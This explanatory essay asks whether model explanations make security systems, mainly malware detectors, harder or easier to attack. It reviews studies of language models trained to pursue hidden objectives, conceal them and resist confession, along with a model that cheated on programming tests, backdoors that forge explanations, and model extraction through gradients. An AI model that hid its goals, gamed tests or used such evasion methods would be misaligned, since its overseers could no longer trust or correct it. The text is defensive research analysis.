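In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether interpretability is needed. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination. In her view, they could often pursue those goals directly, and they overlook other solutions when they treat interpretability as the problem.

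In malware defence, for example, an organisation that wants its detector to withstand attacks can hire skilled people to attack it. If it wants analysts to decide faster, it can give them a sandbox's record of what each file did. The record does not explain the detector, but it may be better evidence about the file than any feature attribution. Nadeem and colleagues report that courts do not admit a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can justify how it relates to the case. Even then, the analyst might show that a file is malicious by examining the file rather than by explaining the detector.

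Lipton, and Doshi-Velez and Kim, also found the word "interpretability" imprecise, but responded by defining narrower properties and tasks. An organisation can ask for a decision tree with at most nine nodes, or for explanations that halve the time analysts spend on false alarms, without defining interpretability. Krishnan could accept these requirements because they are specific and don't depend on the vague word.

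Doshi-Velez and Kim's point about incompleteness is a stronger reply. People can test directly only for goals they have stated and failures they have thought of. An explanation revealed the reliance on start times, a fault that a designer might not think to test for. Krishnan could answer that training on older data and testing on newer data would also have exposed it, and Raff and colleagues recommend splitting data by time for a similar reason. But security researchers use that test because they already know models can fail this way. Krishnan's advice therefore suits the analyst, who mostly needs to know about the file, better than the designer, who is also looking for faults nobody has listed.

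## Whether explanations make a system more secure

Designers can use explanations to look for faults that nobody has listed. People who recommend explanations as a security measure usually claim more, namely that a system which explains its decisions is harder to attack. A typical case would be a malware detector that relies partly on each file's creation date. Its attributions give the date a high score, someone notices, and the vendor retrains the detector before malware authors learn to change the date. The argument has four premises:

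1. The explanation correctly reports what the model relied on.
2. An attack or flaw leaves a trace in what the explanation reports.
3. A person notices the trace and acts correctly on it.
4. The defender gains more from the explanation than the attacker does.

An explanation helps against an attack only if the first three premises all hold for that attack. If each premise held for 80% of attacks, independently of the others, explanations would help against about half of them (0.8³ = 51%). The first two premises can fail because some explanation methods describe the model inaccurately and some attackers manipulate explanations. Even a faithful explanation with a clear trace is useless if the analyst misreads it, and it does harm if malware authors learn more from it than the analyst does.

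### Flaws that explanations have exposed

The best evidence for the argument concerns artefacts, which are accidental patterns in training data that coincide with the right answer. Explanations showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers and that the network-traffic classifier relied on start times. Held-out test data often fails to expose such faults because it usually contains the same artefacts.

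Artefacts matter for security because attackers can often change them freely. A file's author can set its creation date to anything, so if a detector relies on the date, a malware author may be able to evade it without touching the harmful code. A designer who finds the artefact first can remove it from the training data.

Language models also pick up misleading cues. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built AI agents that look for odd behaviour in a model's answers, mostly to real users' prompts. The agents then test possible causes by editing the prompt and running the model again. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B model had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The model answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts.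 When an agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names "max" and "min" had misled it. If a language model that reviews code for malware had a similar weakness, an attacker could exploit it by choosing misleading names.

The agent found this cue by experiment, and each investigation typically cost one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether explanations drawn from a model's internal numbers would help an AI agent predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. The agent saw either the conversation alone or the conversation and the output of one of three interpretability tools. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had planted in models.

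The tools' output usually included both the cue and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's output identified the cue as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The agent had to guess at causes from concepts that appeared near each other, and sometimes guessed wrong.

A designer who suspects that a malware detector relies on creation dates can run a similar experiment by changing the date on some files and rescanning them. The result shows whether the date affected those verdicts, regardless of how good the attributions are. The attributions still help the designer choose which of several thousand features to test first.

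### The audit of a model with a hidden objective

Artefacts arise by accident, but an attacker may plant a flaw and try to hide it. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether auditors could find such a flaw. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit weaknesses in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. The weaknesses included giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or put a country's population in brackets. The researchers also trained the model to conceal what it was doing.

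Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. The teams' methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

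The three successes support explanations less strongly than they appear to. The training data included documents that described the reward models' weaknesses in plain English, so a team that noticed an odd habit could search the data and find a description of it. Someone who poisons a malware detector's training data has no reason to include such a description. The comparison also relies on only one team that lacked the data, and that team may have failed partly through bad luck or lack of skill.

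Interpretability tools did contribute. Auditors used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the objective by inspecting which features were active.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a later experiment in which AI agents repeated the audit. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to success. In one run, an agent suspected from interpretability results that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by further testing. Anthropic had developed the agent on the same audit, so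 these rates may overstate how well it would do on other models.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a similar model that anyone can download. They point out that the autoencoder in the original audit had learned from the audited model's own data, which an outside auditor might not have. With a standard autoencoder, they found one feature that was active when their model exploited several weaknesses. Before they retrained the model, the same feature had responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects. An auditor who did not already know the answer might not have understood the feature, and the researchers were unsure whether it would have helped.

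Interpretability tools had mixed results in larger tests in 2026. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

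With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI model to write many fragments of text, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

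An interpretability tool sometimes made a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts using chat alone, and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 when a second AI model wrote varied prompts for it, so the behaviour was not hard to find with enough questions.

A tool's success also depends on how the model learned the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as recommending Italian food, in small language models. Although most models with the same habit showed it about equally often, some training methods made it much harder for interpretability tools to find. The habit was usually hardest to find when a model had learned it by imitating the answers of another model that already had it. An attacker can choose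 how to train a backdoor into a model, so tests on models that researchers trained for convenience may overstate a tool's chances of finding it.

Audits must also avoid false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors wrongly flagged all three harmless models in the first phase of one exercise.

### What analysts do with explanations

Most analysts who receive explanations have to decide quickly whether an alarm is real, rather than audit a model. The most direct way to test whether explanations help is to compare analysts who see them with analysts who see only the alarm. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) instead compared four styles of explanation with one another.

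The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives, with an AI recommendation beside every alert. They saw four alerts with each style of explanation:

- a bar showing the AI's confidence
- two or three sentences of reasons
- a counterfactual, which describes a change that would have led to a different result (such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats)
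- a hybrid, which showed the confidence bar and gave written reasons on request.

| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) | Decisions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

Participants made significantly more correct decisions with the hybrid or the counterfactual than with the bar or written reasons alone. The hybrid and the counterfactual did not differ significantly. Each percentage comes from only 96 decisions (24 people with four alerts each), so the gap between the best and worst styles is about 16 decisions. Counterfactuals took the most time and effort, which matters to an analyst with 200 alarms a day.

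Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically, while several of the professionals hesitated to trust them. This is a concern when language models write a fluent paragraph beside each alarm, because novices may be the most likely to believe it and are the least able to check it.

The study cannot show whether any of the explanations was better than none, because participants always had one. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were correct. If they were correct 90% of the time, participants would have done better by always following the AI, whichever of the four explanation styles they saw.

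The study's "trust calibration" score has a similar problem. It rose from 54.2 with the confidence bar to 77.9 with the hybrid, but it came from a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the system, so a higher score could also reflect misplaced trust.

A second experiment suggests that analysts may need less information rather than more explanation. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that chooses which facts about a network event to show. Twelve of the 13 participants had never used an intrusion-detection system, which looks for attacks in network traffic. Each participant classified four events with all the facts shown and four with only the assistant's selection.

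With all the facts, participants classified 34 of 52 events correctly, in an average of 187 seconds each. With only the selected facts, they classified 45 correctly, in an average of 142 seconds. SHAP explanations seem to have been available in both conditions, so the experiment mostly shows the benefit of leaving facts out.

Seven of the 11 extra correct answers were about harmless events that the AI had mistaken for attacks. Seven of the 13 participants recognised such an event as harmless when they saw the selection, but none did when they saw all the facts and the explanations. Participants made more mistakes when they saw all the facts, yet they reported slightly more trust in the explanations. In a third condition, they could switch between the selection and the full set of facts, and again none of them recognised the false alarm. That condition always came last, so tiredness may have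 contributed.

These false alarms are a hard test of the claim that people act correctly on explanations. Evidence from DARPA's programme suggested that explanations help most when the AI is wrong, but a SHAP explanation of a wrong verdict lists the features that led to it, which someone new to the subject can mistake for evidence that the verdict is right. Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025), in *PROVEX*, also found that their own explanations could make a false alarm seem justified when the underlying detector flagged harmless but rare events.

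PROVEX adds explanations to an intrusion-detection system that monitors how programs, files and network connections affect one another. In a recorded attack, it highlighted a web server starting a command shell, a program that can be used to control a computer. When Dhanuka and Rastogi removed that event from the data, the system's anomaly score fell by 78% and the alert disappeared. This is good evidence that the explanation identified something the detector relied on in that case.

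Dhanuka and Rastogi promise in their paper's subtitle to increase analysts' trust, but they never tested PROVEX on professional analysts in a formal study. They acknowledge that their claims about usability are based on intuition and limited feedback. Singh and colleagues have not tested ContextBuddy on professional analysts either. Nadeem and colleagues found that few security papers on explanations included any test with users.

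AI agents that investigate alarms may also fail to act correctly on good evidence. In *AuditBench*, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing programs that worked only on the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to programming competitions, a clue to the cheating, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for it. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools distracted agents from questions that would otherwise have led them to the answer. If an agent replaces the analyst, it is therefore still necessary to test what the agent does with an explanation.

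### How much an explanation leaks

An explanation gives information about the model to everyone who sees the explanation. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attackers who used this information to try to copy a model, find out whether a record was in its training data, or reconstruct private data. The review does not cover the use of explanations to evade a detector, although a stolen copy of a model also helps with evasion.

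The success of such an attack does not show how much the explanation contributed, because the attacker might have succeeded anyway. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define marginal leakage by comparing the same attacker with and without the explanation:

Δ = *M*(*A* | *o*, *e*, *K*, *Q*) − *M*(*A* | *o*, *K*, *Q*)

Here *M* measures how well attack *A* succeeds, *o* is the model's ordinary output, *e* is the explanation, *K* is what the attacker already knows, and *Q* is the number of queries the attacker may make. Everything except *e* must stay the same. For example, one study tested an attack meant to identify which recordings of brain activity a model had been trained on. The attack was 58% accurate without counterfactual explanations and 77% accurate with them, a marginal leakage of 19 percentage points.

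Many studies do not isolate the effect of explanations. Liu and colleagues combined explanations with a new way of querying an image classifier, and their attack was much better than older ones at identifying which images the classifier was trained on. The attack was still substantially better than older ones when they removed the explanations but kept a similar way of querying, so crediting the whole improvement to explanations would exaggerate how much explanations leak.

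### Why one gradient can reveal a linear model

Gradients can leak a great deal because they may contain the model's own parameters. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = *b* + *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ

If *x*₁ rises by one and the other features stay fixed, the score rises by *a*₁. The slope for the first feature is *a*₁, the slope for the second is *a*₂, and so on. The gradient lists all these slopes, so it is the complete list of weights. Because it is the same for every input, any single query reveals it.

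A linear version of the toy detector computes the score 10 + 40*p* + 30*w* − 10*s* and raises an alarm above 50. A malware author submits an unsigned file that is packed and writes into another program's memory. The service returns a score of 80 and the gradient (40, 30, −10). The two features that are present account for 70 points, so the constant *b* must be 10. The malware author now knows the whole formula and can calculate, without another query, that an unpacked version would score 40 and raise no alarm.

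How much more an explanation leaks depends on what the service already reveals. If the service gives exact scores, an attacker without gradients can find all the weights of a linear model by submitting one more file than the model has features, provided the files are suitably chosen. That means four files for the toy detector and 50,001 for a detector with 50,000 features. If the service reports only whether each file raised an alarm, the attacker learns much less per query and usually needs far more queries.

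An attacker needs more than one gradient to discover that a model's features interact. The original toy detector adds 50 points when packing and memory-writing occur together, so its gradient is (60, 70, −10) for a file with both features and (10, 20, −10) for a file with neither.

Milli and colleagues, whose work the review describes, studied how many gradient queries an attacker needs to copy a neural network with one layer of *h* internal units between the input and the output. Under certain assumptions, the number grows in proportion to *h* log *h*. With labels alone, it grows at least in proportion to *h* times the number of input features. For 100 units and 10,000 features, ignoring constant factors, the attacker needs several hundred queries with gradients and a million with labels.

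In one experiment, a copy of a network that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. Each gradient query returned more data, a number for every pixel instead of a single digit. But a service that looks for attackers by counting their queries would be much less likely to notice 10 than 1,000. For two larger image networks, reaching a lower accuracy took roughly a tenth as many queries with gradients as with labels.

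### Counterfactuals and private records

A counterfactual explanation shows an attacker where a model changes its decision. If the original toy detector reports that the packed file would have passed if unpacked, the malware author learns how to evade it. With counterfactuals for several different files, an attacker can begin to trace the boundary between files that raise an alarm and files that don't.

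Aïvodji and colleagues used counterfactuals to copy a model trained on census income data. After 1,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original on about 93% of cases, even though the attackers knew only how common each value of each feature was. Khouna and colleagues recovered some decision trees exactly from counterfactuals that made the smallest possible change. Simple trees are attractive because people can read them, but this evidence suggests that a service offering precise counterfactuals may be unable to keep such a tree secret.

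Explanations can also reveal the feature values of the file they describe. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. In the linear toy detector, packing has a weight of 40, and 20% of files are packed, so packing scores 40 × (1 − 0.2) = 32 for a packed file and 40 × (0 − 0.2) = −8 for an unpacked one. Anyone who knows the weight and the average can work out the feature's value from its score.

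Toma and Kikuchi showed that an attacker can exactly reconstruct every feature in this way if the model is linear and the SHAP scores are exact. Real systems usually give estimated scores, which make reconstruction less certain. But Luo and colleagues partly reconstructed private records from explanations produced with services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. If a malware detector examines confidential documents, its stored explanations may therefore need as much protection as the documents, even if none of those documents were in the training data.

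### No uniformly unsafe explanation or uniformly effective defence

Oksuz and colleagues found that more detailed explanations did not always leak more. Some processed versions of gradients helped attackers copy models of simple images but helped less with harder ones. LIME and SHAP scores helped attackers copy several models that used tabular data, but scores for individual pixels did not help them copy image models.

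The success of membership inference from counterfactuals varied just as much. In one test on credit data, the attack identified 5.13% of the training records while wrongly labeling 1% of other records as training records. Random guessing would have identified 1%. On some other data, the attack did little better than guessing. The review concludes that no type of explanation is uniformly unsafe, because the risk depends on the signal it exposes, who obtains it, what they want and what they already know.

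Defences are similarly specific. The review's evidence covers several kinds:

| Defence | What it protects against | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Training that limits the influence of any one record (differential privacy) | Membership inference | Copying the model; reconstructing the file that an explanation describes |
| Clipping, masking or adding noise to attributions | Membership inference, with 46.5% to 95% less leakage in one study | Copying and reconstruction, unless tests show otherwise |
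| Adding noise to the model's confidence scores | Membership inference from those scores | Membership inference from attributions |
| Limiting the number of queries | Attacks that need many queries | Attacks that need few queries or use several accounts |
| Restricting access to stored explanations | Reconstruction from stolen reports | Explanations that attackers compute themselves |

Adding noise to confidence scores leaves the attributions in an explanation unprotected, so Liu and colleagues' attack still ranked a random training record above a random outside record 87% to 89% of the time. Changing the explanations does not guarantee protection either. In one test on image models, small deliberate changes to explanations reduced the accuracy of stolen copies by at most 0.65 percentage points.

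Withholding explanations from outsiders is often the simplest precaution, but attackers can compute some explanations themselves. For example, a malware author who can submit files and see scores can run LIME. A LIME explanation from the vendor then saves the attacker some queries but reveals little else. An explanation reveals much more if the service otherwise returns only a verdict.

### When the analyst's gain outweighs the attacker's

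To compare the two gains, a buyer needs to put them on the same scale. One possibility is the share of malicious files that reach employees. If the detector misses a share *m* of malicious files, and the analyst wrongly releases a share *r* of those that raise an alarm, the total share that gets through is

*m* + (1 − *m*)*r*

Suppose that the detector misses 1% of malicious files and that an analyst without explanations wrongly releases 5% of the malicious files it flags. About six of every 100 malicious files get through. If explanations reduce the analyst's error rate to 2% and attackers learn nothing from them, about three get through. But if attackers use the explanations to raise the detector's miss rate to 4%, the number returns to about six.

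A small improvement in attackers' evasion can cancel a large improvement in the analyst's work, because the analyst never sees a file that raises no alarm. The balance would be better if only the organisation's own analysts could read the explanations and the detector weren't sold to the public, and worse for a public scanning service that returns attributions to anyone who uploads a file. A commercial detector is somewhere in between, because a malware author can pose as a customer and buy a licence.

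None of the analyst studies measured *r* with and without explanations, and the privacy review did not cover evasion. A vendor could estimate the missing numbers by running two tests on its own detector. In one, analysts would sort the same kinds of alarms with and without explanations. In the other, equally skilled attackers with the same number of queries would try to evade the detector, but only half of them would see its explanations.

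## Explanations that an attacker has manipulated

Attackers can forge explanations as well as read them. If a malware author makes the attribution highlight harmless code, the analyst may release a file that the detector correctly flagged. In the earlier calculation, explanations reduced the analyst's wrong releases to 2% of flagged malware, so about three of every 100 malicious files got through. If forged attributions raised that 2% to 20%, about 21 would get through (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208), even though the detector flagged as much malware as before.

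### Changing the verdict, the explanation or both

Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK* sorts explanation-aware attacks by what the attacker can change and what the attacker wants. A malware author can usually change only the input file. Someone who trains the detector or supplies a ready-made one can change the model, but it must still pass the buyer's tests, so it has to be about as accurate as an unmanipulated model or make nearly the same decisions. A dishonest vendor, or an intruder on the vendor's servers, can change the whole system, including the software that produces the explanations. Noppel's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026) treats changes to the training data as a separate case.

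| Attack | Verdict | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-preserving | Changed | Looks as it normally would | A file with a backdoor trigger passes as harmless, and its attribution gives the trigger no weight |
| Prediction-preserving | Unchanged | Changed | Malware raises an alarm, but the attribution points to a printing routine |
| Dual | Changed | Changed | Malware passes as harmless, and the attribution credits a valid signature |

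The prediction-preserving attack threatens the analyst most directly, because it attaches a misleading explanation to a real alarm. It suits a malware author who cannot avoid the alarm but hopes the analyst will dismiss it. When an explanation-preserving attack lets malware through, the file raises no alarm, so the analyst never sees it. The attack instead deceives auditors or programs that check the explanations of passed files for signs of tampering. An attacker can also use an explanation-preserving attack to make harmless files raise alarms with ordinary-looking attributions until the analyst stops trusting the detector.

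Attackers who alter an explanation may want one particular result, any wrong result, or a result that depends on the file being explained. A malware author would probably choose the third, removing only the score for the suspicious code and leaving the rest of the attribution as the analyst expects.

### What attackers have forged so far

Baniecki and Biecek credit Ghorbani and colleagues with the first attack of this kind, published in 2019. It changed images so slightly that the classifier's prediction stayed the same, but the explanation could change drastically. The attackers needed access to the model's internals.

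*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes a later attack that needs less information, using only the predictions and explanations that a classifier returns. The paper tests it on images from 500 classes, with two classifiers and three explanation methods. The attack disturbed the explanations much more than random noise of the same strength did, while the predicted class stayed the same. The altered images differed slightly more from the originals than the noisy ones did, and the attack aimed only to disturb explanations, not to produce a chosen one. Even so, a service that shows its predictions and explanations to strangers gives them what they need for this attack.

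Both attacks concern images. Malware authors have to keep their files working, but they may be freer in other ways, because few people would notice thousands of extra bytes in a program.

Attackers who can change the model can also plant a backdoor, which a trigger in the input activates. The trigger determines the verdict, so explanations tend to highlight it. Two defences for image classifiers, SentiNet and Februus, use explanations to find triggers. Noppel and his colleagues got past both defences with models that give correct predictions and normal explanations until the trigger appears, and then give whatever prediction and explanation the attacker chose. They also attacked an Android malware detector, changing its verdicts and explanations together, and one version of the attack worked against three explanation methods at once.

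Planting such a backdoor through the training data alone is much harder. Noppel describes a master's thesis in which this sometimes worked, but the attacker had to alter every training example and prepare each batch separately. The attack failed when training used a different model of graphics card or a different batch order. A stranger who uploads files to VirusTotal is unlikely to have that much control over training.

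An attacker could instead poison the training data to control a classifier's verdict and later change each input to forge the explanation. Noppel also tested such attacks on image classifiers. This combination is more realistic for malware, because a malware author already has some influence over the training data and full control of the file, but nobody has shown that it works as well against malware detectors.

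Noppel warns that explanations attackers can forge may leave a system more vulnerable than having no explanations, because people accept good-looking ones without scrutiny. This is plausible, since novices in the user studies described earlier sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically even when nobody had tampered with them.

### Defining a robust explanation

A vendor might respond by promising that its explanations are robust. To make such a promise precise, let *h*(*x*) be the explanation of input *x* for a fixed model, and let *x*′ be an altered version of the input. Let *d* measure the distance between two inputs and *D* the distance between two explanations. Noppel and Wressnegger found two main ways to limit how much an explanation may change. Similarity sets a fixed limit ε:

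*D*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*x*′)) ≤ ε

Lipschitz continuity sets a limit that grows with the size of the change to the input, at a rate given by a constant *K*:

*D*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*x*′)) ≤ *K* · *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Their full definitions also allow rescaling one explanation before the comparison, so that only the relative sizes of the scores matter. The examples here omit the rescaling.

If similarity had to hold for every pair of inputs, all files would need nearly the same explanation. Researchers therefore require it only for some pairs, such as nearby inputs, with *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ δ, or inputs that the model puts in the same class. The same-class restriction allows for the fact that "why is this file malicious?" and "why is this file harmless?" are different questions, whose answers may differ a lot. A vendor can also make the promise for one particular file or, much more ambitiously, for every file.

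If an explanation method is Lipschitz continuous, nearby inputs get similar explanations. If the Lipschitz constant *K* is 5 and the attacker can move the input by at most 0.1, the explanation can change by at most 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The vendor can then promise any limit ε on that change of 0.5 or more, but not 0.3, because *K* = 5 would still allow a change of 0.4. In general, ε must be at least *K*δ, where δ is the most the attacker can move the input. Noppel and Wressnegger state this condition the wrong way round in their Lemma 2, as ε ≤ *K*δ. Their proof and diagram both use ε ≥ *K*δ, and Noppel corrects the statement in his dissertation.

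Similarity does not imply Lipschitz continuity. Suppose two inputs are only 0.001 apart and their explanations differ by 0.4. This satisfies similarity with ε = 0.5, but Lipschitz continuity with *K* = 5 allows a difference of at most 0.005.

If the inputs form a continuous range, a Lipschitz guarantee for small changes also holds for large ones. Suppose *K* is 5 and an attacker moves an input by 1. This is equivalent to ten steps of 0.1, each of which changes the explanation by at most 0.5. The total change is therefore at most 5, which is *K* times the distance.

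Yes-or-no features have no such intermediate steps. In the toy detector, changing one feature moves a file by a distance of 1, so no other file lies within 0.1 of it. Any method that always gives the same explanation for the same file therefore meets a promise about changes of up to 0.1, even if the method is easy to fool. A buyer has to check that δ is large enough to include changes that a malware author can make.

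### Different promises under one name

The restriction to one class can decide whether an explanation counts as robust. Suppose an attacker can change one feature of the toy file that scored 90. Unpacking the file moves its gradient by 50, the distance calculated earlier, but the unpacked file raises no alarm, so the same-class restriction excludes it. Removing the memory-writing also changes the verdict, so that file is excluded too. The only other change, adding a signature, doesn't affect the gradient. The gradient is therefore perfectly robust around this file if only files of the same class count, but changes by 50 if all nearby files count.

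Researchers have used the term "attributional robustness" for both kinds of promise. Noppel and Wressnegger report that Wang and colleagues used it for Lipschitz continuity, without restricting it to one class. Ivankay and colleagues, and Sarkar and colleagues, used it for similar explanations for nearby inputs of the same class. A vendor could truthfully cite either definition, so the buyer needs to see the formula, the distance measure, and the values of ε, *K* and δ.

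Even the strictest robustness guarantee doesn't make an explanation informative. A program that gave every file the scores 30, 45 and 5 would satisfy all these definitions with ε and *K* equal to zero, but the analyst would learn nothing from it. Requiring nearby inputs to have identical explanations can even force this result. If small steps connect every input to every other, all inputs must have the same explanation.

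Making explanations robust against one attacker can help another. Suppose a vendor ensures that small changes to a file never alter its attribution much. A malware author who can change the verdict with a small edit then gets a nearly unchanged attribution without extra effort, which is what an explanation-preserving attack needs. If the vendor instead required the attribution to change sharply whenever the verdict does, that would help an attacker who wants both to be wrong and does not care what the new attribution looks like. Noppel and Wressnegger leave the extent of these conflicts as an open problem. Until it is resolved, anyone who claims that an explanation method is robust has to specify which attack it is meant to resist.

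### When the explainer is the opponent

All these definitions assume that whoever provides the explanation wants it to be correct. Fairwashing means using misleading explanations to make an unfair system look fair. Noppel and Wressnegger describe a method by Aïvodji and colleagues in which a biased model makes the decisions, but the explanations come from unbiased models that happen to agree with it. Comparing decisions cannot expose this, because the original model makes every decision. Noppel lists seven fairwashing approaches, including attacks on LIME and SHAP.

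A vendor of malware detectors could have a motive to manipulate explanations. Suppose its detector often flags legitimate programs from small software companies because few customers have installed them. A developer whose program is blocked asks why, and the vendor would like to avoid a dispute. The vendor mostly wants the same thing from an explanation as the analyst does, but it doesn't share this developer's goals.

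Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations cannot serve their purpose in disputes like this, even if nobody forges anything. They reason that a person who wants to contest a decision, or do better next time, needs a true explanation, but a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, only several reasonable ways to summarise what influenced it. The provider can choose among these summaries and has an incentive to pick the one that is hardest to contest.

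To show how much choice a provider has, Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person, described by 12 features. A version of SHAP gave a high score to the first feature, while DiCE gave its highest score to the ninth. The provider can also choose a method's settings and the reference data it compares the person with. The exact shape of the boundary between the model's decisions also affects the explanations, and the provider controls that shape.

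Changing only the reference data can change an attribution substantially. When 20% of the reference files were packed, SHAP gave the toy file 30 points for packing and 45 for memory-writing. If the vendor instead used software installers as the reference, 90% of which are packed, packing would get about 4 points and memory-writing about 61, even though the detector, the file and its score of 90 stayed the same. A vendor tired of complaints about flagging packed programs could publish the new scores to make packing seem less important, without lying about how the detector works.

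Bordt and colleagues also explain why trust between people is a poor guide here. A doctor has a reason to explain decisions well, because bad explanations may lose a patient's trust over the years. Someone who is refused a loan may deal with the bank only once, and has no way to test the explanation or punish a bad one. The blocked software developer is in a similar position.

A regulator, or a contract between a vendor and a customer, could fix the explanation method, its settings and the reference data in advance. That would remove much of the provider's freedom to shape the explanations. But a vendor could still train several detectors of similar accuracy and sell the one with the most convenient explanations.

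The developer can also check some explanations. If the vendor says the program would have passed unpacked, the developer can unpack it and resubmit it. But the vendor can still choose which true counterfactual to mention, and the developer's check actually tests the detector's decisions. This supports Bordt and colleagues' view that examiners would often do better to test decisions directly. For example, an examiner could submit matched programs from large and small companies and compare how often the detector flags each group.

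The argument covers post-hoc explanations of single decisions, and Bordt and colleagues accept that these are useful when everyone's interests agree, as in debugging. Where society is unwilling to give the provider any discretion, they recommend forbidding opaque models and using interpretable or otherwise constrained ones instead, a conclusion close to Rudin's. In malware detection, however, malware writers could also read an interpretable model's rule. Giving an independent examiner confidential access to the detector might avoid this, although how to audit an opaque model remains a research question.

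### Certified explanations

A mathematical guarantee is possible when the provider is honest and only the input is under attack. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify individual pixels of an image explanation. They make 100 copies of the image with random noise, compute an explanation for each, and mark a chosen share of pixels, such as the top 30%, as important. If a pixel gets the same label in clearly more than 75% of the copies, they certify that label. Otherwise they leave the pixel uncertified.

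The guarantee is that no change to the image below a certain total size can alter a certified label. That size is

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the strength of the noise, τ is the required share of copies, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations under the normal curve. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, *R* is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. Because the shares are estimates from samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

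A radius of 0.10 is small, and people would overlook much larger changes. Each image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values in total. If each value runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, an attacker could change about 650 of them by one step each before leaving the certified range.

The researchers tested 12 explanation methods on five image classifiers, using 100 images. They could certify almost no pixels for several gradient-based methods when they computed explanations at the level of the input image. Two other methods, LRP and RISE, gave the best balance between certified pixels and useful explanations.

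The tests also produced a real example of a robust but uninformative explanation. When Anani and colleagues computed plain gradients at one classifier's final layer, they got almost the same grid-like pattern for every image. This explanation was among the easiest to certify, but when they combined four pictures into one image, it was no better than chance at pointing to the correct picture.

The certificate applies only to the simplified map of important and unimportant pixels, so an analyst who looks at the original scores has no guarantee. It also does not cover the verdict, which an attacker might still change. Applying the method to malware would take more work, because adding this kind of noise to a yes-or-no feature produces meaningless values, such as a file that is 0.9 packed. Researchers would need another kind of noise, such as switching features on and off at random, and a radius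 large enough for the extensive rewriting that malware authors can do.

### Training and combining methods

One simple way for defenders without a certificate to make forgery harder is to average several explanation methods, since most attacks target only one. Baniecki and Biecek show a case in which an attacker forged one method's explanation of an image, but the average of three other methods changed less. An attacker who expects this defense can target several methods together, as the backdoor that worked against three methods did.

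Explanation-aware adversarial training changes the model instead. During training, developers create inputs with forged explanations and teach the model to keep its explanations stable on them. Noppel extended three established forms of adversarial training in this way and compared them with three earlier defences. He also tested them against attackers whose target explanation or goal differed from the one used in training. Such tests matter because defenders don't know in advance which explanation an attacker will try to forge. The training is meant to resist altered inputs, so it doesn't protect against a supplier who plants a backdoor in the finished model.

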